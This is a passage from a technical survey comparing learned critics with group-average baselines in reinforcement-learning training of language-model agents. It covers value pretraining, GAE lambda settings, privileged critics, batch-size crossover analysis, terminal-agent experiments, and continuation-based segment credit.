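where $V_{\text{old}}$ is the critic before the update. Qi, Zhou and Lee (2026), in *Best Practice Critic Optimization*, found that explained variance against this target quickly approached 1 while policy training remained unstable. The critic was good at predicting its own earlier predictions. Explained variance is only informative about accuracy when computed against actual outcomes.

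### Cold starts

Critics for language models often started as copies of a reward model, a network trained to score finished responses. *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* (Yuan, Yue and colleagues, 2025) traced PPO's failure on long math solutions partly to this initialization. The reward model had been trained to score only the last token, and it gave low scores to incomplete responses. The critic's predictions therefore rose along every response, even those heading toward a wrong answer. GAE turned each rise into positive credit and passed it back to earlier tokens, so the earliest tokens accumulated the most. The language model's answers became much shorter, and its accuracy fell.

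Yuan and colleagues' remedy was value pretraining. Before any policy update, they sampled responses from a fixed policy and trained the critic on the outcomes. The critic's loss fell quickly at first, as its predictions moved into the right range, and then slowly, as it began to learn which tokens mattered. After 100 policy updates, accuracy on problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) was 20.6% with 50 steps of pretraining, 30.1% with 100 and 25.1% with 150. They suspect that the 150-step version overfitted.

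*VAPO* (Yue, Yuan and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up from the same company, ByteDance, also uses value pretraining. Its full recipe reached 60% on AIME with a 32-billion-parameter model, but only 11% when value pretraining was removed.

Another option is to rely on the critic only as far as it has earned it. Venkatraman and colleagues propose a mixture called TETHER:

$$b_t=(1-\rho)\,b^{\text{LOO}}+\rho\,V(h_t),$$

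where $b^{\text{LOO}}$ is the leave-one-out average of the other attempts' rewards. The weight $\rho$ starts at zero. After each batch, they find the $\rho$ that would have predicted the outcomes best, smooth it, and use it for the next batch. Using it on the same batch would make the baseline depend on the outcomes it is supposed to be independent of.

TETHER beat an ordinary critic on all four tasks, though it did worse than the group mean on a multi-turn Sudoku task. The fitted mixture eventually gave the critic the most weight on Sudoku, even though training with the critic alone went worst there. Venkatraman and colleagues suspect that the damage happened early, while the critic was still poor.

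### The outcome fades over long sequences

The setting $\lambda=0.95$ in PPO for language models comes from work on simulated robots and video games, where rewards arrive along the way and add up. Language-model training usually counts each token as a step and has only a final reward. For a token 100 steps before the end, the weight on that reward is $0.95^{100}\approx0.006$. An agent may write thousands of tokens, so at this setting the final reward has practically no direct effect on the early ones.

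This harms the critic as well as the policy. If the critic's targets use the same $\lambda$, it learns its predictions for early tokens almost entirely from its predictions for later ones, which may also be wrong. Yuan and colleagues therefore gave the two networks separate values of $\lambda$, a method they called decoupled GAE. The critic uses $\lambda=1$, so its target is the actual outcome, and the policy keeps a smaller value to limit noise.

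With both repairs, and responses limited to about 8,000 tokens, AIME accuracy rose from 5.6% for ordinary PPO to 41.9%. Changing only the policy's $\lambda$ gave 34.3% at 0.9, 41.3% at 0.95, 41.9% at 0.99 and 29.4% at 1, so some bootstrapping clearly helped. In the *VAPO* experiments, removing the separate settings reduced the score from 60% to 33%.

An inaccurate critic biases the policy gradient when GAE's $\lambda$ is below 1, as Schulman and colleagues showed. The multiplier then contains the critic's predictions for later steps, and those depend on the action. Yuan and colleagues argue that plugging an arbitrary value function into the policy's GAE adds no bias, but in this case that is true only of the prediction GAE subtracts at the current step.

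A fixed $\lambda$ also treats short and long responses differently. The weights in GAE sum to roughly $1/(1-\lambda)$, which measures how many steps ahead the estimate reaches. The *VAPO* recipe sets this reach to a fixed fraction $\alpha$ of the response length $L$:

$$\frac{1}{1-\lambda}=\alpha L\quad\Longrightarrow\quad\lambda=1-\frac{1}{\alpha L}.$$

With $\alpha=0.05$, the length-adaptive rule gives a 10,000-token response a reach of 500 tokens, compared with 20 at $\lambda=0.95$. Removing the rule lowered the AIME score from 60% to 45%.

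The weight on the outcome is now about $e^{-1/\alpha}$ at the first token and $e^{-1/(2\alpha)}$ halfway through, whatever the length. Later recipes use much larger values of $\alpha$. Qi and colleagues settled on 0.4 for math, and *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Hou, Li and colleagues, 2026) used 1.5 for math with a Python tool.

| Recipe | $\alpha$ | Outcome's weight at the first token | Outcome's weight halfway |
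|---|---|---|---|
| *VAPO* | 0.05 | 0.0000002% | 0.005% |
| Qi and colleagues | 0.4 | 8% | 29% |
| Hou and colleagues | 1.5 | 51% | 72% |

In the original recipe, the first half of a response still got almost all its credit from the critic. With Hou and colleagues' setting, the outcome outweighs all the later predictions combined, even at the first token.

Venkatraman and colleagues found that lowering $\lambda$ from 1 to 0.999888 clearly improved rewards on reasoning puzzles with responses of up to 8,192 tokens. At the first token of the longest responses, the smaller value still leaves 40% of the weight on the outcome. They note that several earlier studies compared 1 only with values so low that the outcome's weight vanished, such as 0.95. Those studies skipped the useful range in between, so a poor result at 0.95 is weak evidence against bootstrapping in general.

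### Bounded predictions and unscaled credits

Qi and colleagues tested these repairs together with some new ones. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 1,460 math problems that it could already solve, so failure to bring the training reward close to 100% would suggest a problem with the optimization rather than a lack of ability. To expose errors in the critic, they set the policy's $\lambda$ to 0.99, which destabilized training that had been stable at $\lambda = 1$.

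One cause was the form of the critic's output. The value of a pass/fail task must lie between 0 and 1, but the usual output layer can produce any number, and it did. Qi and colleagues squeezed its output $z$ into the permitted range:

$$V=R_{\min}+(R_{\max}-R_{\min})\left(\frac12+\frac{1}{\pi}\arctan z\right).$$

This removed the extreme predictions and stabilized training. Switching the critic from bootstrapped targets to actual outcomes made training faster and even more stable.

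They also stopped normalizing the advantages. Many PPO implementations subtract the batch's mean advantage and divide by its standard deviation. As the agent masters its tasks, advantages and updates should shrink toward zero, but dividing by a small standard deviation scales the remaining noise back up. Subtracting the mean can also turn a small positive advantage negative. Removing normalization made little difference to the training reward but improved accuracy on new problems, though the gain was modest on a larger dataset.

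The complete recipe, Best Practice Critic Optimization, also replaces PPO's clipping with a limit on the absolute change in a token's probability. Qi and colleagues compared it with group averages over 16 responses per problem, using the same total number of responses and the same limit on updates. The critic-based method did better on about 40,000 math problems with the 1.5-billion-parameter model. It also did better with one of two 30-billion-parameter models and was about level with the other. When a language model graded open-ended answers against a rubric, the critic-based method learned faster, but group averages eventually caught up.

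These results show that a well-built critic can replace group sampling in single-turn tasks. But the critic-based runs covered 16 times as many problems per update, so better credit assignment within a response may not be why the critic worked. The comparison also left out the computation and memory that the critic needs.

### Keeping up with the policy in agent training

Values depend on the current policy, so every policy update makes the critic slightly out of date. Hou and colleagues studied this problem in agents trained asynchronously, where each attempt enters training as soon as it finishes. They sample one attempt per task, which avoids waiting for the rest of a group but leaves the critic as the only source of a baseline.

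Their method updates the critic twice for every policy update. They found that the critic's gradients were far larger than the policy's and traced this to the attention layers, which relate tokens to one another. They therefore froze those layers in the critic and trained the others. They also pretrained the critic extensively to address the cold start.

| Variant | AIME 2025 | BeyondAIME |
|---|---|---|
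| Full method | 97.3% | 74.8% |
| One critic update per policy update | 95.0% | 69.8% |
| Attention layers not frozen | 90.6% | 74.5% |
| Average of a task's last 8 rewards as baseline | 79.8% | 55.3% |

BeyondAIME is a harder set of math problems, and the agents in these tests could run Python. The extra critic update mattered more on one benchmark and the frozen layers mattered more on the other, so it is uncertain how much each contributed. The running average did much worse, which is better evidence that a learned critic was useful.

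Tool output creates a further difficulty. It gets no credit itself, but ordinary token-level GAE would still run through every token of a long log. Hou and colleagues connect the last token of one action directly to the first token of the next:

$$\delta=r+\gamma V(\text{start of next action})-V(\text{end of this action}).$$

This skips the critic's predictions inside the log. It filters out only part of the randomness in the environment's feedback, although they describe it as filtering that randomness out. If a flaky test happens to pass, the value at the start of the next action rises, and the action that ran the test is still credited for the lucky result.

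They also tried assigning one value and one advantage to each turn. After 400 updates, the better of two versions scored 87.3% on AIME 2025 and 62.8% on BeyondAIME, compared with 89.8% and 66.8% for token-level values. In the search agent that Ren and colleagues studied, a critic's predictions varied mostly between turns. Math turns contain long chains of reasoning, so predictions may vary more within them.

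The closest test to long agent work was SWE-Bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real software repairs, with up to 300 turns per attempt. A 30-billion-parameter model went from 23.0% to 29.8% with the single-attempt, critic-based method, and to 27.0% with GRPO and the same clipping. The 2.8-point difference is 14 tasks, which is suggestive but small. In the math runs, each batch of 128 attempts covered 128 tasks for the critic-based method and 16 for GRPO, so greater task variety may explain some of its advantage there. The method was also used in the agent training of GLM-5.2, an open model with 750 billion parameters.

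### Critics that see the answer

The critic is needed only during training, so it can receive information that the policy never gets. In the repair task, the hidden tests or a known correct patch would help the critic recognize the wrong edit immediately. A critic with such inputs is called privileged.

Let $z$ be the extra information. The baseline $V(h_t,z)$ adds no bias if, given the history, $z$ is independent of the action now under credit. The two factors can then be averaged separately:

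$$\mathbb E\big[V(h_t,z)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid h_t)\,\big|\,h_t\big]=\mathbb E\big[V(h_t,z)\mid h_t\big]\cdot\mathbb E\big[\nabla\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid h_t)\,\big|\,h_t\big]=0.$$

The last factor is zero for the same reason that an ordinary baseline does not bias the gradient. A reference answer, a correct patch, the grading tests and a scoring rubric all satisfy the condition, because they exist before the agent acts. For example, Wei and colleagues give the critic of their terminal agent the grading tests and the target state of the machine. A critic can also use other attempts at the same task and their rewards, because those attempts run independently.

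The critic's input must not include the attempt's later actions, later tool output or final reward. A critic that received the final reward could predict it perfectly. Its explained variance would be 1, every multiplier at $\lambda=1$ would be zero, and the policy would learn nothing. The outcome can also leak less obviously, for instance if the critic trains on an attempt before scoring it. Venkatraman and colleagues compute an attempt's advantages before adding the attempt to the critic's training data.

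This guarantee applies when the critic is used only as a baseline. If $\lambda$ is below 1, errors in a privileged critic bias the gradient just as errors in an ordinary critic do.

Giving the critic a reference answer or other attempts does not change the true value of a history, because neither changes what a fixed policy will do. These inputs seem to make that value easier for a limited network to estimate, since a perfect critic wouldn't need them. Liang and colleagues instead describe their privileged critic as gaining information that the history lacks, which seems less accurate. A hidden condition of the environment would be different, because it can reveal something about the outcome that can't be inferred from the history.

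Venkatraman and colleagues tested privileged critics with $\lambda=1$ throughout, so the extra inputs could help only by reducing noise. Privileged information helped most on Sudoku, where their 4-billion-parameter model filled in one cell per turn and the critic received the solved grid. Without the solution, the critic would have to solve much of the puzzle to know whether a half-filled board could still be completed. Privileged critics also did better on a mixture of reasoning puzzles and on predicting the inputs and outputs of programs, where the critic received only the other attempts and their rewards. But each critic run used two more eight-GPU machines than the matching group-average run, so these comparisons were not at equal compute.

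More accurate predictions from the critic don't guarantee a better policy. When Qi and colleagues gave the critic the reference answers, the model learned faster on the small dataset but began to overfit sooner. On the larger dataset, the answers improved results. In the rubric task, giving the critic the rubric raised explained variance without improving the reward.

Liang and colleagues give the critic two labeled attempts at the same problem, one successful and one failed. If the other attempts all failed, the critic gets two of them and the correct answer. Average accuracy over five math benchmarks rose from 43.5% with ordinary PPO to 50.3% for a policy with 4 billion parameters, and from 47.9% to 51.6% for one with 8 billion. For the smaller policy, accuracy fell to 44.1% without the labels and was 45.6% when the critic got only the correct answer. With the labeled attempts, accuracy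 was 47.8% even when the critic had only 0.6 billion parameters.

They also compared the critics' predictions with the average outcome of 256 continuations from each of many intermediate points in the training data. Near the end of a response, the mean squared error was about 0.05 for the privileged critic and 0.15 for the ordinary one. The privileged critic gave a higher value to a prefix from a successful attempt than to one from a failed attempt about 94% of the time, compared with 78% for the ordinary critic.

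Both critics did much worse at predicting how value changed from one step to the next. In the two kinds of reasoning step that made up about 90% of the sample, the correlation between predicted and measured changes was near zero for the ordinary critic and about 0.2 for the privileged one. Some of this weakness may come from measurement noise, because the difference between two averages of 256 pass/fail outcomes can have a standard error of up to 0.044, which could hide small changes. Even so, a critic can be good at telling whether an attempt is going well and still be a poor guide to which step made the difference. The policies trained with these critics used $\lambda=1$, where telling whether an attempt is going well is enough to reduce noise, whereas bootstrapping would have relied on the predicted changes between steps.

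## Learned value baselines and group averages compared in experiments

Most comparisons between critics and group averages use a single batch size, but which method performs better can depend on the batch size. Averaging over more attempts reduces noise but not bias, so a critic whose advantage estimates are less noisy but slightly biased should help most when attempts are few, and a group average should catch up as the batch grows. Wei and colleagues tested this prediction with more than 1,200 training runs, 96 of them on language models.

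They used the same update rule throughout and changed only the source of the advantages, so in their results "PPO" refers to runs that used a critic and "GRPO" to runs that used a group average. They also varied how heavily the PPO runs bootstrapped by changing the length-adaptive setting $\alpha$. The outcome's weight at the first token of a long attempt is close to zero at $\alpha=0.1$, 14% at $\alpha=0.5$ and 51% at $\alpha=1.5$.

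### Alignment and noise scale

Wei and colleagues judge a gradient estimate by its direction, because common optimizers largely even out differences in its length. Let $g$ be the true policy gradient, $\hat g$ the estimate from one attempt, and $\mu=\mathbb E[\hat g]$ the average of that estimate. Two quantities describe the method that produced it:

$$c=\cos(\mu,g),\qquad \nu=\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\hat g)}{\|\mu\|^2}.$$

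The alignment $c$ is 1 if the gradient estimate points in the right direction on average. Bootstrapping from an inaccurate critic can lower $c$. Subtracting a group mean leaves it at 1, because this shrinks the expected gradient without changing its direction. The noise scale $\nu$ is the same measure that grew with the number of actions in the pendulum and running-robot tasks.

A batch of $B$ attempts gives $\mu$ plus noise, and the variance of that noise is $\nu\|\mu\|^2/B$. The average squared length of the batch gradient is therefore $\|\mu\|^2(1+\nu/B)$. Its component along $g$ averages $c\|\mu\|$, because the noise averages to zero. Dividing this component by the typical length gives the expected cosine similarity between the batch gradient and the true one:

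$$\mathbb E[\cos(\hat g_B,g)]\approx\frac{c}{\sqrt{1+\nu/B}}.$$

When $B$ is much smaller than $\nu$, quadrupling the number of attempts roughly doubles the cosine. Once $B$ is much larger than $\nu$, the cosine levels off at $c$.

Suppose a critic gives $c=0.8$ and $\nu=1{,}000$, and a group average gives $c=1$ and $\nu=4{,}000$. These values are invented to show how one method can overtake the other.

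| Attempts per update | Cosine with critic | Cosine with group average |
|---|---|---|
| 128 | 0.27 | 0.18 |
| 2,048 | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| 4,333 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| 65,536 | 0.79 | 0.97 |

Setting the two cosines equal gives the batch size at which they cross:

$$B^*=\frac{q\,\nu_{\text{GRPO}}-\nu_{\text{PPO}}}{1-q},\qquad q=\left(\frac{c_{\text{PPO}}}{c_{\text{GRPO}}}\right)^2.$$

Lighter bootstrapping typically raises both the alignment and the noise scale of the critic-based estimate. With $c=0.98$ and $\nu=2{,}500$, the crossing point in the example moves from about 4,300 attempts to about 34,000. If both methods have the same alignment and the critic has less noise, the group average never overtakes the critic.

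The formula fits the simulated control tasks well. Wei and colleagues froze policies during training and estimated each true gradient from about two million attempts. They then measured $c$ and $\nu$ at the largest batch size and predicted the cosine at smaller ones. The median error was 0.003 for the running robot and 0.015 for the pendulum.

For the running robot, the critic-based estimates always had lower alignment than the group average from update 500 on. They had a lower noise scale in only 66 of 90 comparisons, so in the other 24 the critic reduced accuracy without reducing noise. The loss of alignment from heavy bootstrapping also grew as training went on.

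### Batch size, bootstrapping and horizon

The next table shows the training results. "GRPO from 256" means that GRPO led at a batch of 256 attempts and at every larger batch tested. "Tie from 256" means that PPO no longer led at 256 or above and the two tied at the largest batch. Wei and colleagues counted a difference of at most two standard errors as a tie.

| Task | $\alpha=0.1$ | $\alpha=0.5$ | $\alpha=1.5$ |
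|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, 5 actions | GRPO from 4 | GRPO from 4 | GRPO from 4 |
| Pendulum, 25 actions | GRPO from 256 | GRPO from 1,024 | GRPO from 1,024 |
| Pendulum, 200 actions | GRPO at 65,536 | Tie at 65,536 | Tie at 65,536 |
| Running robot, 5 actions | GRPO from 16 | GRPO from 16 | GRPO from 16 |
| Running robot, 25 actions | GRPO from 4,096 | Tie at 16,384 | PPO still ahead |
| Running robot, 200 actions | Tie from 256 | PPO still ahead | PPO still ahead |
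| Math, one answer | GRPO from 1,024 | Tie from 1,024 | Tie from 256 |
| Terminal agent | Not tested | Tie at 2,048 | Tie at 2,048 |

Within each control task, only the horizon changes, and longer tasks mostly favor the critic. This is clearest on the pendulum with heavy bootstrapping, where GRPO takes the lead at 4 attempts when the task lasts 5 actions, 256 when it lasts 25 and 65,536 when it lasts 200. The math and terminal runs differ in model, data and length, so the later tie for terminal agents fits this pattern but can't be attributed to the horizon alone.

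In math, the best critic setting raised a 3-billion-parameter model's score by 2.7 points with 4 attempts per update and by 1.9 points with 16. With 1,024 attempts, GRPO scored 48.3%, level with the two critic settings that used less bootstrapping and 2 points above the one that used the most.

In the control tasks, PPO with no bootstrapping scored within 0.004 of PPO with $\alpha=1.5$ at every batch size, on a scale from 0 to 1. The lightly bootstrapped critic therefore worked as a better baseline in those runs, and its predictions of later steps added almost nothing. A good result for a critic does not by itself show that bootstrapping identified which steps mattered.

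### Terminal agents at three batch sizes

The terminal runs most closely resemble long agent work. A 4-billion-parameter model issued shell commands for up to 64 turns, and hidden tests scored the result. The setup largely followed *Tmax* (2026), a training recipe for terminal agents by Ivison, Yin and colleagues. With GRPO, the model made 16 attempts at each task, while with PPO it made the same total number of attempts spread over 16 times as many tasks. Every run lasted 200 updates.

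The scores below are averages over two sets of command-line tasks, 89 from Terminal-Bench 2.1 and 98 from TB-Lite. The model scored 18.0% before training.

| Attempts per update | GRPO | PPO, $\alpha=0.5$ | PPO, $\alpha=1.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 29.1% | 33.8% | 32.0% |
| 512 | 32.9% | 37.5% | 38.8% |
| 2,048 | 38.9% | 39.1% | 38.5% |

PPO beat GRPO by up to 5.9 points at batch sizes of 128 and 512, and all three methods tied at 2,048. But each number comes from one training seed, and the standard errors of 0.5 to 0.9 points reflect only repeated tests of the finished agent, not variation between training runs. The ranking of the two critic settings reverses between 128 and 512, which suggests caution about gaps of a point or two. But both settings beat GRPO at both sizes, so the overall pattern is more convincing than any single gap.

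GRPO may have performed worse partly because Wei and colleagues dropped groups whose attempts all had the same reward, which left it with fewer useful attempts than the nominal batch size. The *Tmax* recipe replaces such groups with new ones. Doing this would have strengthened GRPO's updates but required more compute.

PPO with 128 attempts per update matched GRPO with 512 at about a quarter of the estimated compute, 91 GPU-hours against 342. The 91 hours exclude about 50 spent pretraining the critic, which all the PPO runs shared. For a team training only one agent, the comparison would be about 141 hours against 342. Neither total includes the processors that run the sandboxes (isolated machines in which agents execute commands), and GRPO needed four times as many attempts. At 2,048 attempts, GRPO needed 18–29% less compute than PPO to reach the same accuracy.

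### A full-size critic for a 122-billion-parameter agent

In *T1*, Yang, Shi and colleagues at Tencent (2026) trained a 122-billion-parameter terminal agent for tasks that can take more than 300 tool calls. Their critic was a second copy of the agent's network with an output layer that predicts value, and the agent and critic took turns on the same GPUs. Each update used one attempt at each of 512 tasks. They set $\lambda=1$, so the critic served only as a baseline.

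Yang and colleagues warmed up the critic before the main run by training it together with a policy for one pass over about 14,600 terminal tasks, then keeping the critic and discarding the policy. In the main run, the critic's explained variance never fell below zero and settled between 0.71 and 0.86. In an earlier run without this warm-up, it started at −33.6 and was negative for 30 of the 58 logged updates. At −33.6, the variance of the critic's errors was about 35 times that of the rewards, so subtracting its predictions added a lot of noise.

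The warm-up probably explains most of the difference at the start. The later levels are harder to compare because the two runs also used different tasks and rewards. The main run's rewards depended partly on how many tests each task had, and a critic can sometimes predict that number from the task description. Some of the 0.71 to 0.86 may therefore come from recognizing the task rather than from tracking progress on it.

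#### Counting passed tests

Many training tasks were too hard for the agent to solve completely, so a pass/fail reward would have given nearly every attempt a zero. Yang and colleagues instead counted the individual tests that an attempt passed:

$$r=\frac{P}{20},$$

where $P$ is the number of passed tests. The typical task had 4 tests and about nine in ten had 20 or fewer, so a few rewards could exceed 1. They chose the count over the fraction passed because they had designed harder tasks to have more tests. Passing 10 tests out of 20 earns 0.5, whereas passing 2 out of 4 earns only 0.1.

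If the bug repair had eight hidden tests and a failed attempt passed five of them, its reward would be 0.25 instead of 0. The agent can then learn from attempts that fail to different degrees. Yang and colleagues call this a dense process reward, but it is still a single score given at the last token. Finding the right file and making the wrong edit share the same 0.25, and only the critic's baseline gives them different credit.

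Rewarding the number of tests passed also changes what the agent is trained to do. Completely solving a four-test task earns 0.2, less than passing only half the tests in a twenty-test task. In experiments with a 27-billion-parameter model, the reward encouraged agents to work longer and longer to pass more tests. In the main run, the average attempt grew from about 10 turns to 21 and then leveled off.

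#### The short GRPO run

The agent began at 49.4% on Terminal-Bench 2.1 (44 of 89 tasks) after supervised training on demonstrations, and reached 64.0% (57 tasks) after 110 updates. Yang and colleagues tested a checkpoint every ten updates and reported the best one, so the 64.0% is probably slightly too high.

They had earlier tried GRPO with the same tasks, reward, harness and number of devices. Its training reward fluctuated without a trend, and it scored 51.7% after both 10 and 20 updates. The critic-based run reached 56.2% after 10 updates and stayed between 55.1% and 57.3% from update 20 to update 60. At equal training length, the gap was about four tasks, and Yang and colleagues report that repeated tests of a single checkpoint can differ by about three. The 64.0% score came after 90 more updates, so comparing it with GRPO's 51.7% would attribute the effect of that extra training to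 the critic.

Yang and colleagues blame GRPO's result partly on groups in which every attempt gets the same reward, since these give no gradient. Counting the tests passed should make such groups rarer, because failed attempts can pass different numbers of tests. But many ties would remain, because the median task has only four tests.

They also point out a practical advantage of using one attempt per task. Their system launched 560 attempts for each update, kept the first 512 to finish, and canceled the rest. GRPO compares attempts within a group, so dropping the slow ones would remove part of that comparison. But the canceled attempts came disproportionately from the hardest tasks, so canceling them biased the training data toward tasks that finish quickly.

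#### Better predictions without better rewards

In runs with a 27-billion-parameter model, Yang and colleagues doubled the critic's learning rate relative to the policy's. Explained variance rose from −39 to 0.11, but the reward stayed flat, even though the change should have removed most of the noise from the advantages. They concluded that the tasks and the reward were the bottleneck. If nearly every attempt at a hard task scores zero, a critic can predict the zeros accurately, but that gives the policy no successful attempts to imitate.

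Wei and colleagues found a milder version of this in math. By the last token of a response, a critic that saw the reference solution had an explained variance of 0.97, compared with 0.53 for one that did not. Yet the policies trained with the two critics scored within 0.3 points of each other on average. The critics were almost equally accurate near the start of a response, where the solution is less useful for predicting the outcome.

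In the main T1 run, the largest benchmark gains came when explained variance was highest. Yang and colleagues take this as a sign that the policy needed a well-calibrated critic to improve further. The gains and explained variance could also both have risen because training had gone on longer.

These runs also do not show how much the test count helped. An earlier run with pass/fail rewards rose from 43.8% to a peak of 47.2%, but it started from a model without the supervised training, used other tasks, and lacked a correction that keeps the network's internal routing the same in sampling and training. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that reward, data, initialization and routing all changed together, and that only a matched pass/fail run could separate their effects.

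### Why one coding team chose PPO

In the *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026), the KwaiKAT team at the Chinese video company Kuaishou gives three reasons for training its coding agent with PPO.

When a harness summarizes old context or hands work to a subagent, one long attempt becomes several training samples with different beginnings, and one team found it difficult to define a consistent group baseline for them. A critic can value each piece from its own history. A group method can instead compare whole attempts and give each attempt's result to all its pieces, since they share one outcome. *ClawGym II* (Song, Bai and colleagues, 2026) rebuilds the pieces into a tree of model calls and adapts both PPO and GRPO to it. Cursor's coding agent, described in the *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), also learns from several attempts per task even though summaries divide its attempts into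 chained pieces. Group averages therefore seem workable for split sessions, though they need extra engineering.

The second reason is that a critic can use information that the policy never sees. Kuaishou's critic may receive the final pass/fail result, test outcomes and even later turns, which is much more than the grading tests that Wei and colleagues gave their critic. The final result depends on the actions being credited, so it fails the condition for a harmless baseline. The agent's training reward rose steadily, but the team also added many smaller rewards and penalties, so it is unclear from the curve whether hindsight helped.

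The team's third reason is that PPO can penalize a bad tool call or a harmful edit at the turn where it happens. That ability comes mainly from the extra penalties, which a critic trained only on the final result would not supply.

The finished agent scored 65.2% on SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark of software tasks, but that score reflects the whole training recipe. The team's account of its failed runs is more useful for comparing algorithms. The team first blamed unstable training on the learning algorithm and spent considerable effort on tuning. An audit then found that about 16% of attempts had at least one failure caused by the sandbox. After the team cut the error rate below 2%, collapses became about ten times rarer. An unreliable environment can easily hide a real difference between PPO and GRPO or create the appearance of one.

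### Teams that kept group averages

Tai and colleagues kept leave-one-out averages for their research agent because the method needs no learned value model and because subtracting the mean without dividing by the standard deviation suits their reward. A language model grades the agent's answers on a continuous scale, and its grades vary slightly when it grades the same answer again. Dividing by a small standard deviation would magnify those differences. Each round of sampling collects 16 attempts at each of 32 tasks and supplies two updates of 256 attempts.

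Cursor's team likewise reports having to minimize the bias from transforming the advantage. Ivison and colleagues use groups of 32 because larger groups made training less likely to collapse. The later *CoTrace* (2026) reuses their trainer for a terminal agent, including the replacement of uniform groups.

Others doubt that a critic can learn well enough from sparse outcomes. *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) lists memory use, unstable training and biased predictions as reasons to avoid a critic, but it also criticizes group averages for failing to separate critical actions from irrelevant ones. *Enhancing the Code Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs via Consistency-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which studies models that reason about code without acting as agents, describes the value function and bootstrapping as "both unnecessary and harmful" when each attempt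 gets one reward. Poor initialization or a small $\lambda$ can cause this kind of failure, so these results are a reason to distrust badly trained critics more than critics in general.

The *Tmax* recipe uses 256 attempts per update, as Tai and colleagues did. This is in the range where Wei and colleagues' critics did better, so a critic is worth testing in these systems, but one seed with a 4-billion-parameter model is not enough to predict that it would do better there too.

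### When a critic is worth its cost

A critic is worth using only if the sampling it saves outweighs the compute needed to train and run it. In the terminal experiments with 2,048 attempts per update, training with a critic took about 1.2 to 1.4 times as much compute as GRPO to reach the same result. Generating attempts took about 80% of GRPO's GPU time, and slow sandboxes, paid tools and language-model judges add to the time or money each attempt requires. The more each attempt requires, the more likely a critic is to be worth using.

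The evidence favors a critic for long tasks when a team can run only a few hundred attempts per update, particularly if several runs can share the same pretraining. A critic is also the natural choice when the agent cannot restart the same task many times, since a group average requires repeated attempts. Giving the critic information that exists before the agent acts, such as the grading tests, may help, though it made little difference in Wei and colleagues' math runs.

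Group averages make more sense than a learned value baseline when batch sizes are in the thousands, when a value network would not fit in memory, or when training is too short to justify warming one up. They work best on tasks that the agent sometimes solves and sometimes fails, and in environments where attempts finish at about the same time.

Light bootstrapping looks safer for teams that train a critic. In Wei and colleagues' math runs, $\alpha=0.1$ never scored more than 0.2 points above $\alpha=0.5$ at any batch size, and it scored more than a point below at every batch size of 256 or more.

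## Segment credit computed from outcomes without a judge

A critic used only as a baseline can't mark a wrong edit as a mistake when the attempt succeeded, and bootstrapping passes the critic's errors on to the policy. Other methods compute credit for each segment from final outcomes. They rerun the agent from intermediate points, compare attempts that passed through the same state, measure how knowing the outcome changes the probability of an action, or track how likely a known answer becomes as the attempt goes on.

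### Continuations from each cut point

The most direct way to find the value of an intermediate point is to run the policy from there several times and count the successes. Each of these fresh runs is a continuation. Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *VinePPO*, replaced PPO's critic with continuations. They cut a math solution after each reasoning step, fed the text up to each cut back to the model, and sampled $K$ continuations. The value estimate at a cut and the credit for segment $j$ are

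$$\hat V(h_j)=\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}R\big(\tau_j^{(k)}\big),\qquad \hat A_j=\hat V(h_{j+1})-\hat V(h_j).$$

For the last segment, the actual reward replaces $\hat V(h_{j+1})$. With enough continuations of the bug repair, the estimates would approach 0.4, 0.7, 0.2 and 0.6, and the differences would approach the true credits. The estimates have no systematic error, because no network has to generalize from other attempts, but they are noisy when $K$ is small. If the success rate at a cut is $p$, the standard error of its estimate is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/K}$. A credit is the difference between two such estimates, so its standard error is about 1.4 times as large.

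| Continuations per cut | Standard error of a value at $p=0.5$ | Standard error of a credit |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.35 |
| 9 | 0.17 | 0.24 |
| 200 | 0.035 | 0.05 |

With four continuations at each end, a segment that leaves a 50% chance of success unchanged still gets nonzero credit 73% of the time. This matters because Kazemnejad and colleagues found that most steps in a math solution barely change the chance of success. But the noise averages out over many attempts, and it partly cancels within a single attempt because an estimate that is too high at one cut raises the credit of the segment before it and lowers the credit of the segment after it by the same amount.

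In *Segment Policy Optimization*, Guo, Xu and colleagues (2025) consider four or nine samples sufficient, partly because the variance of a pass/fail outcome is at most 0.25. That bound is little support, since it holds for any reward between 0 and 1. The better argument for a small number of samples $K$ is that it worked in training.

In the VinePPO experiments, models with 1.1 and 7 billion parameters did better with continuations than with PPO or GRPO on two sets of math problems. Accuracy improved as $K$ rose from 1 to 3 to 9. Each update took up to five times as long as with PPO for the smaller model and up to twice as long for the larger one, but the smaller model still matched PPO's best accuracy in about a third of the time, and the larger one in about two thirds. PPO's critic had an explained variance of 0.7 to 0.9, yet when Kazemnejad and colleagues used it to pick the best of five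 possible next steps, it did little better than chance for most of training. These experiments predate value pretraining and separate settings of $\lambda$ for the critic and the policy, so the advantage of continuations over a current critic may be smaller.

#### Fewer cuts and reused samples

Guo and colleagues need fewer continuations because they cut less often. They find the tokens to which the model gave a low probability, where a solution could have gone another way, and cut after every fifth one. With nine continuations per cut, a 1.1-billion-parameter model reached 56.7% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, compared with 45.7% for GRPO.

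The segment method also updates only the low-probability tokens. Adding this restriction to GRPO raised its accuracy to 53.6%, and removing it from the segment method lowered accuracy to 55.0%. Segment credit therefore added 9.3 points without the restriction but only 3.1 with it. Much of the method's benefit may come from concentrating the update on tokens where the model had a real choice, which requires no continuations.

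The tree version of segment policy optimization trains on its sampled continuations, whereas VinePPO discards them after counting successes. It branches six ways at each of three levels, sets the value of each node to the average of its children's values, and compares each node with its siblings. A 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model trained this way scored 73.6% on MATH500 with a limit of about 2,000 tokens, compared with 62.0% for GRPO. With a limit of 32,000 tokens, the scores were 84.8% and 84.0%. The method mostly taught the model to reach an answer sooner, which is consistent with its training under limits of 2,000 and then 4,000 tokens.

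#### Restoring the agent's environment

For a 60-turn agent, running four continuations from every turn would mean 240 extra runs. They would average half the length of a full attempt, so assigning credit within one attempt would take about as much computation as 120 full attempts. Running continuations only from the start and every ten turns after it would reduce this to about 14. A later section covers measured token use.

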